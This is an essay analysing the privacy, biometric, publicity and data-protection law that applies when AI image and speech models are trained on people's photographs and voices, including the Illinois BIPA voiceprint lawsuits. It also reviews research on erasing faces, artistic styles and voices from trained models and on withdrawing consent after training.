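Suppose a man photographs his friend Ana at a barbecue and posts the picture on Flickr under a Creative Commons licence that allows commercial use. A developer downloads it and trains an image generator on it. Ana could look for help in four areas of law:

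| Area of law | What it protects | When Ana would have a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Intimate facts and secluded moments | The picture shows something she could expect to keep private, such as an illness |
| Data protection | Information about an identifiable living person | The developer has no legal ground for using the picture, or wrongly ignores her objection |
| Publicity | A person's identity as a means of selling things | Someone uses her face, or a recognisable imitation of it, commercially |
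| Biometrics | Measurements of the body that can identify someone | Someone scans her face without the permission that the law requires |

Privacy law in the United States would probably not help Ana, because she was standing among friends and the picture reveals nothing intimate. European data protection law treats a photograph of a recognisable person as personal data, so the developer needs a legal ground for using it, whatever licence the photographer chose. That ground can be consent, but developers often rely on "legitimate interests" instead, which requires them to weigh their own purpose against the effect on the person. In May 2025 a court in Cologne let Meta train on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts on this ground, partly because users could object. In Europe, then, Ana can probably object to the use of her picture, but the developer may not have to ask her first.

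Professional photographers handle these claims through model releases, but older releases may not mention AI. In March 2022 Getty introduced a release form that explicitly covers biometric data and machine learning. Very few snapshots on Flickr come with any release.

### Faces from Flickr

In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a collection of about a million photographs for research on facial recognition. Existing systems made more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with other people, and IBM wanted to give researchers a more varied set of faces. It took the pictures from Yahoo's published collection of 100 million Flickr photographs and videos, all under Creative Commons licences. IBM added measurements of each face, such as the distances between its features, and estimates of age and gender.

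Olivia Solon of NBC News reported in March 2019 that IBM had told neither the photographers nor their subjects about the collection. Greg Peverill-Conti, a public relations executive in Boston, had more than 700 photographs in it. "None of the people I photographed had any idea", he told her. IBM offered to remove pictures on request but had not published a list of them, so NBC News built a search tool. The tool searched by Flickr username, so people looking for pictures of themselves had to know who had taken them.

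The next day Ryan Merkley, chief executive of Creative Commons, replied that "copyright is not a good tool to protect individual privacy". Version 4.0 of the organisation's licences expressly excludes privacy and publicity rights. Even if Peverill-Conti had reserved all his rights, the people in his pictures would still have depended on him to notice the copying and sue, and IBM could have argued that its research was fair use.

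Some subjects objected less to the research than to how researchers had obtained their pictures. MegaFace, a University of Washington dataset, also came from Flickr and included childhood pictures of Chloe Papa, whose mother had posted them in 2005. Papa told Kashmir Hill and Aaron Krolik of *The New York Times* in 2019 that artificial intelligence was cool, but that "generally you ask people to participate in research".

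Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk, two Illinois photographers who appeared in some of their own pictures, sued IBM and several companies that had obtained its dataset. Their claims relied on the state's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), which requires a company to get written permission before collecting a scan of someone's face. The act excludes photographs, but judges have held that it can cover a scan made from one.

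A judge in Chicago let most of the claims against IBM proceed in 2020. The claims against the other companies were harder to sustain because BIPA is a state law and those companies had handled the dataset elsewhere. Microsoft and Amazon won on that ground in 2022. Google won a dismissal in March 2024 because the plaintiffs had not shown that its alleged violations took place in Illinois (Kim, 2024, *Google Defeats BIPA Suit Over IBM Face Dataset, For Now*). The plaintiffs tried again, and in its next brief Google (2024) also argued that their allegations did not support an inference that it had used their data to improve its products for profit.

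Another case tested whether a company can be excused because there are too many people to ask. Clayton Zellmer, who did not use Facebook, sued its owner, Meta, for scanning his face in pictures his friends had uploaded. The trial judge thought BIPA could not apply, because Facebook could not get consent from everyone in its users' photographs. According to Mintz's *String Of Numbers Or Identifier*, a federal appeals court rejected that reasoning in 2024, because the act protects everyone whose biometric data a company holds. Meta still won, because the strings of numbers it made from Zellmer's face could not identify him.

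These suits were about recognising faces, but NVIDIA built its Flickr-Faces-HQ dataset, also from 2019, to train a program that makes realistic pictures of people who don't exist. It holds 70,000 portraits under open licences. People can ask NVIDIA to remove a picture, but only after the photograph has been given a special tag on Flickr, put under a more restrictive licence or taken out of public view. Each of these steps requires access to the photographer's account, so if Ana's picture were in the dataset, she would have to persuade her friend to make the change.

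BIPA also fits IBM's dataset better than an image generator. IBM measured each face and stored the results. A developer of an image generator adjusts weights to reduce errors across whole pictures, and needn't describe any face separately.

### Private pictures in LAION-5B

In September 2022 an artist who uses the name Lapine searched LAION-5B for her face with Have I Been Trained, Spawning's search tool. She found two pictures her doctor had taken in 2013 while treating her for a genetic condition. She had signed a form that allowed their use only in her medical file. The doctor had died in 2018, and Lapine suspected someone had taken the pictures from the practice's files. Benj Edwards of Ars Technica then found thousands of similar patient photographs in the dataset, though some of those patients may have agreed to publication. A LAION engineer advised people to ask the hosting website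 to take such pictures down, since LAION held only links.

The doctor, or whoever inherited the doctor's rights, may well have owned the copyright in the pictures of Lapine. If so, a developer could have bought a valid copyright licence for them, but her privacy complaint would have been just as strong because it concerns a breach of medical confidence.

In 2024, Human Rights Watch searched LAION-5B for photographs of children. Its researcher, Hye Jung Han, found 170 from at least ten Brazilian states, and then 190 from across Australia. One showed two boys, aged three and four, in front of a mural, with a caption that gave their full names and the name of their preschool in Perth. Han examined fewer than 5,850 entries, less than 0.0001 percent of the dataset. Because she was looking for children, her results can't be extrapolated to the whole dataset, but they show that such pictures were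 easy to find. LAION promised to remove the photographs she reported.

Some images would be wrong to train on even with a licence and consent. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than 3,000 entries in a LAION dataset that he suspected of linking to pictures of child sexual abuse, and outside experts confirmed about 1,000. LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version in August 2024.

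Filters miss a lot at this scale. The compilers of CommonPool, a web collection even larger than LAION-5B, used software to blur faces. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Rachel Hong and colleagues (2025) estimated from a small sample that the software had missed about 102 million faces. They also found passports, credit cards and job applications in the collection.

A developer might argue that the pictures were already online and that training reveals nothing new, which is often true of the model but less so of the dataset. Carlini and colleagues extracted near-copies of training pictures from Stable Diffusion, including a portrait of the evangelist Ann Graham Lotz, but models mainly memorise pictures that appear many times in the training data, and private snapshots seldom do. Human Rights Watch found that LAION's public, searchable list contained captioned links to pictures that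 families had posted where few people would come across them.

Human Rights Watch also warned that people use AI tools to make sexual fakes of children. Removing a child's picture from the training data would not prevent this, because a classmate can upload one photograph of the child to a tool that never trained on it. Protecting the child requires a rule against making and sharing the fakes.

### Nine lawsuits in Illinois

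Seven people from Illinois sued nine technology companies between 11 and 13 May 2026. The plaintiffs are the retired Chicago television journalists Carol Marin and Phil Rogers, the audiobook narrators Lindsey Dorcus and Victoria Nassif, and three podcasters. The defendants are Adobe, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, Google, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Samsung, according to Meisel (2026), in *Tech giants sued over ‘stealing’ voices of well-known journalists, voice actors*.

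The plaintiffs allege that the companies took their voiceprints by training speech models on their recordings without telling them. Their 2026 complaint against Google describes a voiceprint as a mathematical record of pitch, timbre, resonance and habits such as accent and cadence. They compare it to a fingerprint because a person cannot replace a voice as they could a stolen credit card.

BIPA protects voiceprints but doesn't define the term. Before collecting one, a company must tell the person in writing what it is for and how long the company will keep it, and get a written release. The company must also publish a schedule for destroying the data, store it with reasonable care, and not sell it. A person can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or actual damages if they are higher.

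The plaintiffs claim under five subsections of the act and argue that the damages for each should be added together. If so, each person could receive between $5,000 and $25,000, and a class of 10,000 people between $50 million and $250 million. Earlier settlements involving many people were large. Loevy & Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026), by the plaintiffs' law firm, lists a $68.5 million settlement over Instagram and $1.4 billion that Meta paid to Texas under a similar law. In the first BIPA settlement over voiceprints alone, Whole Foods paid $300,000 to 330 warehouse workers, or about $900 each before any deductions, as Meisel reports.

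Much of the complaint against Google concerns the company's other practices. To clone a voice with Google's Custom Voice service, customers need a recording of the speaker saying "I am the owner of this voice" and agreeing to the cloning. According to the plaintiffs, Google sought no similar consent from the people whose recordings trained its basic models. In the complaint against NVIDIA, they make the same point about a voice-cloning model that the company told customers to use only with speakers who had consented. These practices suggest that both companies understood why consent matters for cloning, but they do not show that either company used the plaintiffs' recordings.

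In late July, Google and Meta asked the judges to dismiss the suits, arguing that the plaintiffs had alleged no facts showing that their recordings were in the training data. Google told Judge April Perry that it trains on licensed YouTube content. It also argued that the plaintiffs had not alleged facts showing that it extracts voiceprints or that the public would recognise any of them in its synthetic voices, according to Shopifreaks' *Google and Meta move to dismiss voice actors' AI training suits* (2026). The plaintiffs had based their allegations partly on inference, because the companies do not disclose their sources. Neither Perry nor Judge Steven Seeger, who has the Meta case, appears to have ruled by early December.

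A YouTube licence may not settle the matter. If a television station uploaded Marin's broadcasts, the station accepted YouTube's terms and gave the licence, and Marin may never have seen those terms. BIPA requires a release from the person whose voiceprint a company collects, so the station's permission would not be enough if Google had collected Marin's.

### Does training take a voiceprint?

Speaker recognition software typically turns a clip into a list of a few hundred numbers. Its developers train it on thousands of labelled speakers until clips of the same person give similar lists and clips of different people do not. To compare a stored list u with a new list v, the program calculates their cosine similarity, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. If the score passes a threshold, the program reports a match. Someone can then identify the speaker in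 an unknown clip by comparing it with a recording of a known person, and Marin's five decades of broadcasts would supply many such recordings.

A company that only wants to produce speech has no reason to run such comparisons. The plaintiffs' case therefore depends on an argument with two premises:

1. BIPA covers a measurement of a voice that could identify the speaker, even if nobody ever uses it for that.
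2. Training a speech model on a recording produces such a measurement.
3. So training without the speaker's written release violates BIPA.

The best support for the first premise comes from *Delgado v. Meta*. Natalie Delgado, an Illinois resident, used the audio functions of Facebook and Messenger and sued Meta for taking her voiceprint. Meta asked for judgment without a trial, arguing that it had only recordings and had never used them to identify her. Judge Susan Illston refused in May 2026. She ruled that the case depended on whether Meta could identify Delgado, and the law firm Barnes & Thornburg quotes the ruling that "BIPA applies if it could". Delgado had produced evidence that Meta's systems could connect recordings with accounts, partly by estimating likely matches. Illston also rejected Meta's argument that a voiceprint exists only if the speaker has submitted a sample under their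 own name.

Illston declined to say exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint. In July she refused Meta permission for an immediate appeal, according to MLex's *Meta fails to get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026), so a trial may come before any appeal. The ruling is of limited help to the journalists. Kaamel's *When Does Public Audio Training Become Voiceprint Collection?* points out that Delgado gave her voice to Meta directly, while the journalists still have to connect their broadcasts to a particular training set.

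In a related case, musicians say that Google took their voiceprints to train Lyria, its music generator. Google (2026) makes the fullest case against the second premise. It argues that, by the musicians' own account, the company removed names from the recordings, and cut up and mixed the recordings together, which is the opposite of isolating one person's voice. Google also published the 800 million weights of a related model, Magenta RealTime, and says the musicians have not found any voiceprints in them. It adds that a model can learn to sing in a baritone voice without storing any particular singer's voice.

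Whether Google is right depends on how a developer builds the model. Many synthesisers contain a separate speaker encoder, which produces a voiceprint for each clip. *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (Jia et al., 2018) describes a well-known Google design in which the encoder was trained to check whether two clips came from the same person. Running Marin's broadcasts through such an encoder would produce numbers that can identify her, even if the developer used them only to tell the synthesiser which voice to produce. On Illston's reading, that could be enough.

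Newer systems that learn to predict sound codes may have no encoder of this kind. The plaintiffs quote a Google description of such codes as capturing "speaker characteristics", and infer that training embeds those characteristics in the weights. But the same reasoning would apply to an MP3 file, which is also a compressed recording that captures the speaker's characteristics, and BIPA does not cover ordinary recordings.

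A trained model may still be good at telling speakers apart, including people who were absent from its training data. Somebody could use that ability to make a voiceprint, but it doesn't show that the model already contains Marin's. But the musicians' failure to find a voiceprint among 800 million numbers is only weak evidence that none is there. Carlini and colleagues found near-copies in Stable Diffusion only through an enormous search, and nobody appears to have run a comparable search for individual speakers in Google's model.

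A more specific lead in the complaint against NVIDIA is the company's documentation for Magpie, a speech synthesiser, which describes using speaker verification models to score the synthesiser's output in a later stage of training. This scoring normally compares the voiceprint of a generated clip with that of a real one. If the real clip was a plaintiff's recording, NVIDIA would have computed a voiceprint from her voice, even if it discarded the voiceprint straight afterwards. The documentation does not show whose recordings NVIDIA used.

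The plaintiffs have a plausible claim if a company ran their recordings through a speaker encoder, but a poor one if it only trained a model to predict sound. They will probably learn which happened only if a judge lets the cases proceed and orders the companies to disclose how they trained their models.

BIPA also attracts plaintiffs because fair use is a defence to copyright claims but not to privacy claims. Matthew Kugler, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Bloomberg Law that the new suits might avoid that defence, according to ABA Journal's *Musicians in this state are suing AI companies under biometric privacy law*. Google argues that federal law displaces the musicians' state-law claims because they are really copyright claims. That argument has some force when a musician's real complaint is that a company copied a song. It is less convincing against a narrator whose publisher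 owns the recording, because she has no copyright claim of her own.

### Imitation without training

Midler's imitator was a human being, and no machine had learned from Midler's records. A model can also learn from a person's recordings without ever sounding like them. Complaints about training and complaints about imitation therefore have to stand on their own:

| | The output sounds like the person | The output does not |
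|---|---|---|
| The developer trained on the person's recordings | Yin in Beijing; Lehrman and Sage against Lovo, on their account | Marin and the other journalists, on Google's reading of their complaint |
| The developer did not | Midler; Tsuda, if the uploader told the truth | Nobody has a complaint about their voice |

Kenjiro Tsuda is a Japanese actor known for his deep voice in animated series such as *Jujutsu Kaisen*. An anonymous TikTok account posted more than 180 videos about urban legends, narrated in a voice that sounded like his, and earned roughly $3,000 to $4,700 a month. Tsuda sued TikTok to have the videos removed. According to *Voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda's lawsuit over AI voice cloning dismissed* (Amber V, 2026), TikTok replied that the voice was a generic male one and that the uploader had described it as AI "trained on the voice of a friend".

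On 30 September 2026 the Tokyo District Court dismissed Tsuda's claim because the account had already closed. Presiding Judge Aya Takahashi nevertheless wrote that the human voice is "symbolic of individual personality, just like one's portrait", and that using it without permission, with an obvious intention to exploit its commercial appeal, infringes the right of publicity (*Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case*, Associated Press report carried by WGAU, 2026). No Japanese court had recognised this before, and no Japanese statute protects voices directly.

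Tsuda lost, so the court did not need the passage about voices to reach its result, and a higher court may disagree with it. The court's reasoning also rests on commercial appeal, which a famous actor has and a private person usually lacks, so it offers little to a volunteer whose LibriVox reading someone clones. But the reasoning does not seem to depend on what the uploader trained on. Even if the friend's voice really was the source, the uploader could have chosen it because viewers would take it for Tsuda's.

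David Greene, a former host on the American public radio network NPR, is in a similar dispute with Google in California. He says the male voice in Google's NotebookLM, which turns documents into podcast-style conversations, is his. Google says it hired a professional actor for the voice. *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reports that a judge rejected Google's early request to dismiss the case in October 2026. If Google is right about the actor, Greene's complaint about training fails, and his complaint about imitation depends on whether listeners recognise him and whether Google meant them to.

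American publicity law varies by state. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects any voice readily identifiable with a particular person, whether real or simulated. It also applies to anyone who distributes software made mainly to produce unauthorised copies of people's voices or likenesses. Illinois added digital replicas to its publicity law from January 2025. The musicians suing Google also rely on the Illinois law, and Google replies that earning money from a product trained on someone's voice is not the same as using that person's identity to sell it.

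The NO FAKES Act, a bill in the US Congress, would create a national right over realistic digital replicas of a person's voice or appearance. It would limit a living adult's licence to ten years, require a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and make platforms take down unauthorised replicas on request. Senators introduced it in 2024 and again in April 2025, and neither chamber voted on it that year. The bill will lapse if the present Congress does not pass it before ending in January 2027.

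These laws cover output, so a company that trained on Marin's broadcasts but sold only voices that don't sound like any particular person would probably break none of them.

### Which remedies reach recorded people

A licence to use a picture or recording includes the consent of the people in it only if they have given that consent to the rights holder, for example in a model release that names machine learning. A stock agency can get such releases from paid models, but they are not available for a picture of a crowd.

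Most opt-outs do even less for the people in the pictures, because they let the website's owner or the photographer object instead. The European right to object belongs to the person in the picture, but she can use it only if she knows the picture is in the dataset. Lapine found hers only because she could search the dataset for her face. A developer who offered that search to everyone would have to build a searchable index of faces, which is the kind of tool that many of the people in the pictures fear.

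Getting consent from strangers in pictures raises the same difficulty. A developer would have to identify everyone at a street festival before asking them, probably by face recognition. European law excuses companies from notifying people when this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Asking is often easy with speech, because an audiobook or a broadcast usually names the speaker. For example, a developer who wanted to train on Marin's reports could have written to her.

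Users can also consent by accepting a service's terms, though this kind of consent can be weak. In September 2026 a judge dismissed a Californian Messenger user's suit over an alleged voiceprint, brought under an anti-hacking law, after finding that the user had authorised the use of his voice data (Kimery, 2026, *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*). Terms like these cannot bind someone who only appears in another user's video.

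Developers can also protect people without finding them, by removing their faces or voices from the training data. *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (Yang et al., 2022) found that blurring the faces in ImageNet, a collection used to train programs that recognise objects, reduced accuracy by at most about one percentage point. An image generator can't learn to draw convincing faces from blurred ones, but its developer could use faces from pictures with releases and blur the rest. For speech recognition, software can replace the speaker's voice and keep the words. This is of little use for training a synthesiser to sound natural, because it has to learn the human voice.

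A ban on unauthorised replicas is the only one of these remedies that protects people whose recordings no developer used. It would help Tsuda, and a child whose classmate makes a fake picture of them, but not Lapine, whose complaint is that strangers could find her medical photographs. She needed LAION to remove the links and the hosting site to delete the files.

If a developer left out private pictures, computed no voiceprint without a release and blocked recognisable imitations, the remaining complaint would come from someone like Ana, whose ordinary picture slightly changed the model's weights but left no trace of her. She could still object that nobody asked her. But the objection's third premise is weakest in her case, because the generator has not exposed, measured or imitated her, and a passer-by in the background of a published street photograph puts up with more.

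## Withdrawing permission after a model is trained

Someone who agreed to training may later change their mind. Suppose a narrator, Irene, lets a company train a speech model on twenty hours of her audiobooks in 2024 and withdraws her permission in 2026. The company can delete her files the same afternoon, but the model will work exactly as it did that morning. Her objection is that she has no way back:

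1. People who permit a use of their work or voice should be able to withdraw that permission, at least for later uses.
2. Nobody can take a recording or a picture out of a model after training.
3. So people who permit training lose a power over their work or voice that they should have kept.

### Why deleting the file changes nothing

Imagine a model with a single weight, w, that trains on recording A and then on recording B. If g_A(w) is the change that recording A calls for when the weight is w, training gives:

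w₁ = w₀ − g_A(w₀)

w₂ = w₁ − g_B(w₁)

Deleting A from the disk afterwards does not change w₂. If the company had kept a record of A's change, it could reverse that step and get w₀ − g_B(w₁). But a model that had never trained on A would have ended at w₀ − g_B(w₀). The results differ because A had already moved the weight when the program computed B's change. In a real model, an early recording slightly affects each of the millions of steps that follow.

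A company that runs a model on its own servers can at least switch it off. Once it publishes the weights, it can't switch off the copies other people download. Anyone could download the first public versions of Stable Diffusion, and their licence was irrevocable, though it asked users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version.

### Retrain, unlearn, filter or pay

Retraining without the withdrawn work is the only sure way to remove its effect. Stability's chief executive at the time put the cost of training the first Stable Diffusion at about $600,000. Spending that each time a photographer withdrew would be unreasonable, but a single retraining that left out 80 million withdrawn pictures would cost less than a cent per picture. Larger models cost far more to retrain, but developers replace their models often, and leaving withdrawn work out of the next one costs little more than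 keeping a list of what to exclude.

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been used. In image and speech generation, researchers usually have the narrower goal of stopping the model from producing a particular style, face or voice.

A company can also filter a model's use by refusing certain requests or checking the output before a user receives it. This doesn't change the weights, so anyone who has them can run the model without the filter.

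Finally, the developer can pay. Anthropic's settlement with authors who sued it required the company to pay them and destroy its pirated copies of their books, but not the models it had trained. Payment helps Irene if she thinks the fee was too low, but not if she no longer wants a machine to speak in her voice.

### Erasing a style from an image generator

Most erasure methods change what a particular name in the prompt does. One of the earliest, known as ESD, starts with two noise estimates that the original network makes for the same noisy picture. One, ε(∅), uses no caption, and the other, ε(c), uses a caption such as "Van Gogh". The difference between them is the push that the name gives the picture. Developers then train a copy of the network so that, when the caption contains the name, it produces

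ε* = ε(∅) − λ[ε(c) − ε(∅)]

where λ sets the strength. The name now pushes pictures away from the painter's style.

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced a faster method, UCE, which needs no further training. It edits W, a table of weights that turns the words of a prompt into signals for the picture. It looks for the new W that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ‖W·cᵢ − vᵢ‖² + Σ‖W·cⱼ − W_old·cⱼ‖²

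The first sum covers the names to erase, cᵢ, and ties each to a substitute signal vᵢ, such as the one for plain "art". The second covers the names to keep, cⱼ, and penalises any change to their signals. A computer can solve this directly. The method erased up to 100 artists' styles with little damage to other pictures. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a later method erased 100 celebrities in 4.3 seconds on one processor.

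Speed is therefore no obstacle, but many erasures do not last. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, used seven methods to erase 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then fine-tuned each model on pictures of other celebrities, as a well-meaning developer might, and asked it for portraits of the erased ones. Recognition software counted how often the right face appeared:

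| Method | After erasure | After unrelated fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% |
| SHS | 7.5% | 89.3% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% |
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% | 96.5% |

UCE held up well, but it works best on things that have a name. When Suriyakumar and colleagues used it to erase violence, self-harm and similar content, 65 percent of the test prompts still produced unsafe images, even before any fine-tuning.

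Erasing styles has proved more durable than erasing faces. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, erased Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and then fine-tuned the model on four photographs of a dog. With ESD, ordinary prompts for his paintings produced his style 2 percent of the time before the fine-tuning and 8 percent afterwards. Prompts designed to defeat the erasure succeeded much more often, and the rate for one type rose from 26 to 58 percent. With UCE, the rate for ordinary prompts stayed at 2 percent, but about a quarter of the designed prompts still produced the style. Li and colleagues' own method kept the rate for designed prompts to about 20 percent after the same fine-tuning. They acknowledge that neither it nor similar methods can guarantee that the style stays erased if someone deliberately retrains the model on it.

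If an illustrator withdraws permission, erasing her name from the model can stop casual users from getting her style by typing it, which is more protection than copyright would give her. But her drawings of mushrooms also helped teach the model what mushrooms look like, and erasing her name does not undo that. Anyone with the weights and a few of her drawings can also restore her style, just as they could add it to a model that had never trained on her work.

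### Erasing a voice from a speech model

The same problem is more severe for voices, because many speech models can copy a stranger's voice from a few seconds of audio. In *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could lose the ability to copy particular people. They trained VoiceBox, a design from Meta, on Libriheavy, a large collection of LibriVox readings. They then randomly chose ten readers for removal, with an average of twenty minutes of speech each.

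Their method relies on how VoiceBox chooses a voice. It reads a text in the voice of a sample if it has one, and otherwise in a random voice that changes with each attempt. The researchers kept the original model fixed as a teacher and gave it only the text. They gave a copy of the model the same text plus a sample from one of the ten readers, and trained it to match the teacher's random voice. The copy thus learned to ignore those readers' samples. They kept training it on real recordings of everyone else so that it would not lose its general ability.

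The researchers measured success by comparing voiceprints of the sample and the output, where a higher score means more similar voices. They also retrained a model from scratch without the ten readers. Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, later applied the teacher method to another model, F5-TTS, and compared it with a method of their own that suppresses a voice while the model is running:

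| Test | Voices to remove: before | After | Other voices: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues: retraining without the ten readers | 0.708 | 0.687 | 0.649 | 0.643 |
| Kim and colleagues: teacher method | 0.708 | 0.169 | 0.649 | 0.631 |
| Lee and colleagues: teacher method on F5-TTS | 0.657 | 0.510 | 0.678 | 0.549 |
| Lee and colleagues: suppression during use | 0.657 | 0.477 | 0.678 | 0.678 |

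The first row matters most for Irene. Retraining is the most thorough remedy available, but it barely reduced the model's ability to copy the ten readers, because the model had learned to copy voices in general from thousands of other people. Retraining would completely remove Irene's recordings from the model, but it would do almost nothing to stop the model from imitating her.

The teacher method did much better in the original study, where its score of 0.169 was about what the voices of two different people would get. It worked less well on F5-TTS, where it took 430 hours of training on two processors, left a clear resemblance and made the model worse at copying other voices. Lee and colleagues, who ran that test, had a rival method to promote, but they used the original team's published code. Their own method needs no training and only one sample of the voice, and it also works for people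 who were never in the training data. But it runs alongside the model, so a user with the weights can leave it out.

Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, made that point about all such filters, so they changed the weights of a third model, StyleTTS2. They tried to remove 1, 15 and 100 voices and largely succeeded up to 15. They did not solve the problem of speech that no longer resembles the person in the sample but closely resembles someone else on the removal list. Real lists could be longer. If 2 percent of the 6,736 readers in Libriheavy withdrew, the list would have about 135 names.

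To stop a model from copying Irene's voice, the company needs recordings of her, so she can't have it both block her voice and delete all her recordings. Kim and colleagues add that blocking one person's voice may also stop people who sound like her from using the system.

### Eighty million withdrawn pictures

The largest attempt to withdraw pictures came through Spawning's registry, which Stability had promised to respect when it trained Stable Diffusion 3. The deadline for registering was 3 March 2023, according to The Decoder's *Artists remove 80 million images from Stable Diffusion 3 training data*. Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023) reports that only about 40,000 of the 80 million works on the list by then came from individual requests. Platforms and large rights holders registered the rest. Many of those works' artists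 may therefore never have made a decision themselves, and the platforms' opt-outs are no better evidence of what they wanted than silence would have been.

The opt-out list came to about 1.4 percent of LAION-5B. Stability released Stable Diffusion 3 in 2024 without publishing a list of its training pictures, so artists could not check whether the company had kept its promise. The promise never covered versions 1 and 2, which had already been trained on the pictures and remained available for download. AI as Normal Technology's *Artists can now opt out of generative AI. It's not enough* criticised the arrangement as another way for developers to pass their costs on to others.

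LAION's removal of links to suspected child abuse images, which had led it to withdraw its dataset, was much more urgent. LAION (2024) describes how it made the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, released that August. Child protection organisations in Britain and Canada supplied 16.2 million digital fingerprints of known abuse images and links, and the Stanford researcher David Thiel supplied more. LAION had computed fingerprints for its own entries in 2023, so it could compare the lists without opening any pictures. It removed 2,236 matching links, many of them probably dead, and the links to children's private pictures that Human Rights Watch had reported. About 5.5 billion pairs remained.

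LAION urged everyone who still had the old list to switch to the new one, or to delete any entries the new one lacked. There is no equivalent way to remove those entries from a model trained on the old list. The Stanford report had recommended that developers stop distributing such models "where feasible", according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). When the clean dataset came out, Thiel said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models", ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports.

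That same week, Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, the site where most people downloaded it. More than two years later, Li and colleagues used version 1.5 for most of their experiments on erasure. Their use was harmless, but it shows that the removal did little to take the model out of circulation.

### What European law lets people withdraw

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), withdrawing consent applies only to future processing, so training done while Irene's consent was valid stays lawful. If the company has no other legal ground for keeping her recordings, it must delete them at her request. Whether it must also change the model depends on whether the model itself contains personal data.

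In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said a model is anonymous only if the chance of getting personal data out of it is insignificant. Regulators decide this case by case. The Board gave the example of a model fine-tuned to mimic one person's voice, which does contain personal data. Irene would therefore have a strong claim against a clone of her voice and a much weaker one against a general model that learned from thousands of readers. An illustrator's drawings of mushrooms usually contain no personal data except her name, so the GDPR would give her little protection.

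The opinion also covers models whose developers broke the law during training. Regulators can impose fines, suspend the use of the data, or order the erasure of all or part of the dataset. Fox Rothschild's *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed personal* (2024) explains that in the most serious cases they can order the deletion of the model itself, if this is proportionate. They can consider whether the developer could retrain the model instead, and CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* lists retraining among the measures they might order. *Processing Personal Data in the Context of AI Models* notes that erasing data from a model may be technically complex, and the tests on voices support this.

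If a company trains a model unlawfully but makes it anonymous before anyone uses it, the original breach should not make later use unlawful, according to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*. Regulators could still penalize the company for the training. For someone whose photograph left no trace in the weights, this means the model can stay in use even if the developer had no right to the photograph.

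### American orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began ordering companies to delete models before image generators became popular. Its best-known case concerned Everalbum, the maker of the photo storage app Ever. The FTC alleged that the company turned on face recognition automatically for most users, who could not turn it off, and that it indefinitely kept the pictures of people who closed their accounts after promising to delete them. Under a settlement the FTC announced in January 2021, Everalbum had to delete those pictures and the models and algorithms it had developed from its users' uploads. It also had to get express consent before using face recognition on anyone's pictures again.

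In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to destroy any algorithms built from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete pictures from its face recognition system and the models built from them. Amazon's settlement that year over its voice assistant, Alexa, is closer to Irene's case. Amazon paid $25 million for keeping children's recordings too long, and it may not improve its products with voice recordings that customers have asked it to delete.

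These orders show that deleting a model is a practical remedy when one company holds it. But they punish companies for deceiving people or collecting data unlawfully, and Irene's company did neither. The Illinois plaintiffs, who want a court to order models destroyed or retrained, likewise say the companies never had permission. A company under such an order also can't delete copies of the weights on other people's computers.

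### Does an irreversible use need stronger permission?

Since nobody can reliably undo training, some objectors conclude that developers need better permission at the start:

1. The harder it is to undo a use, the clearer the permission for it must be.
2. Training on a work and publishing the weights is very hard to undo.
3. So a developer needs clearer permission for this than for uses that people can stop later.

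Medical practice supports the premise that consent should be more explicit when a decision is harder to reverse. American rules for publicly funded sterilisations, for example, require thirty days between the patient's written consent and the operation, while a patient can agree to a blood test by holding out an arm. For an artist, agreeing to training is harder to reverse than refusing, because permission cannot effectively be withdrawn once the model is trained. On this argument, silence or a clause about "new features and services" is too weak a basis for training.

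The best reply is that publication has always been irreversible. A photographer who sold a picture to a magazine in 1970 could not collect the copies from people's homes. French law lets authors who change their minds withdraw a work from their publisher, but they must compensate the publisher first, and readers keep the copies they have bought. People who publish generally accept this, and few think that magazines need the kind of consent that surgeons do.

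An objector can answer that a magazine from 1970 still contains the same photograph, and the photographer could refuse to let anyone reprint it, while a model keeps producing new things. This difference is real, but it also applies to people who learn from a work. When a painter exhibits her work, other painters can learn from it and paint new pictures for the rest of their lives, and she can't stop them.

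The argument for a right to withdraw depends on how much a person loses without one. One photograph among billions changes a model so little that the photographer has almost nothing to take back, so the reply about publication is enough in her case. Linda Johnson loses far more. Many researchers have trained speech synthesisers only on her LibriVox readings and published the weights, and she cannot stop those programs from speaking in her voice. Publishing a photograph in a magazine does nothing comparable to the photographer. For a model of one person's voice, the argument is sound, and a general dedication to the public domain is not enough permission.

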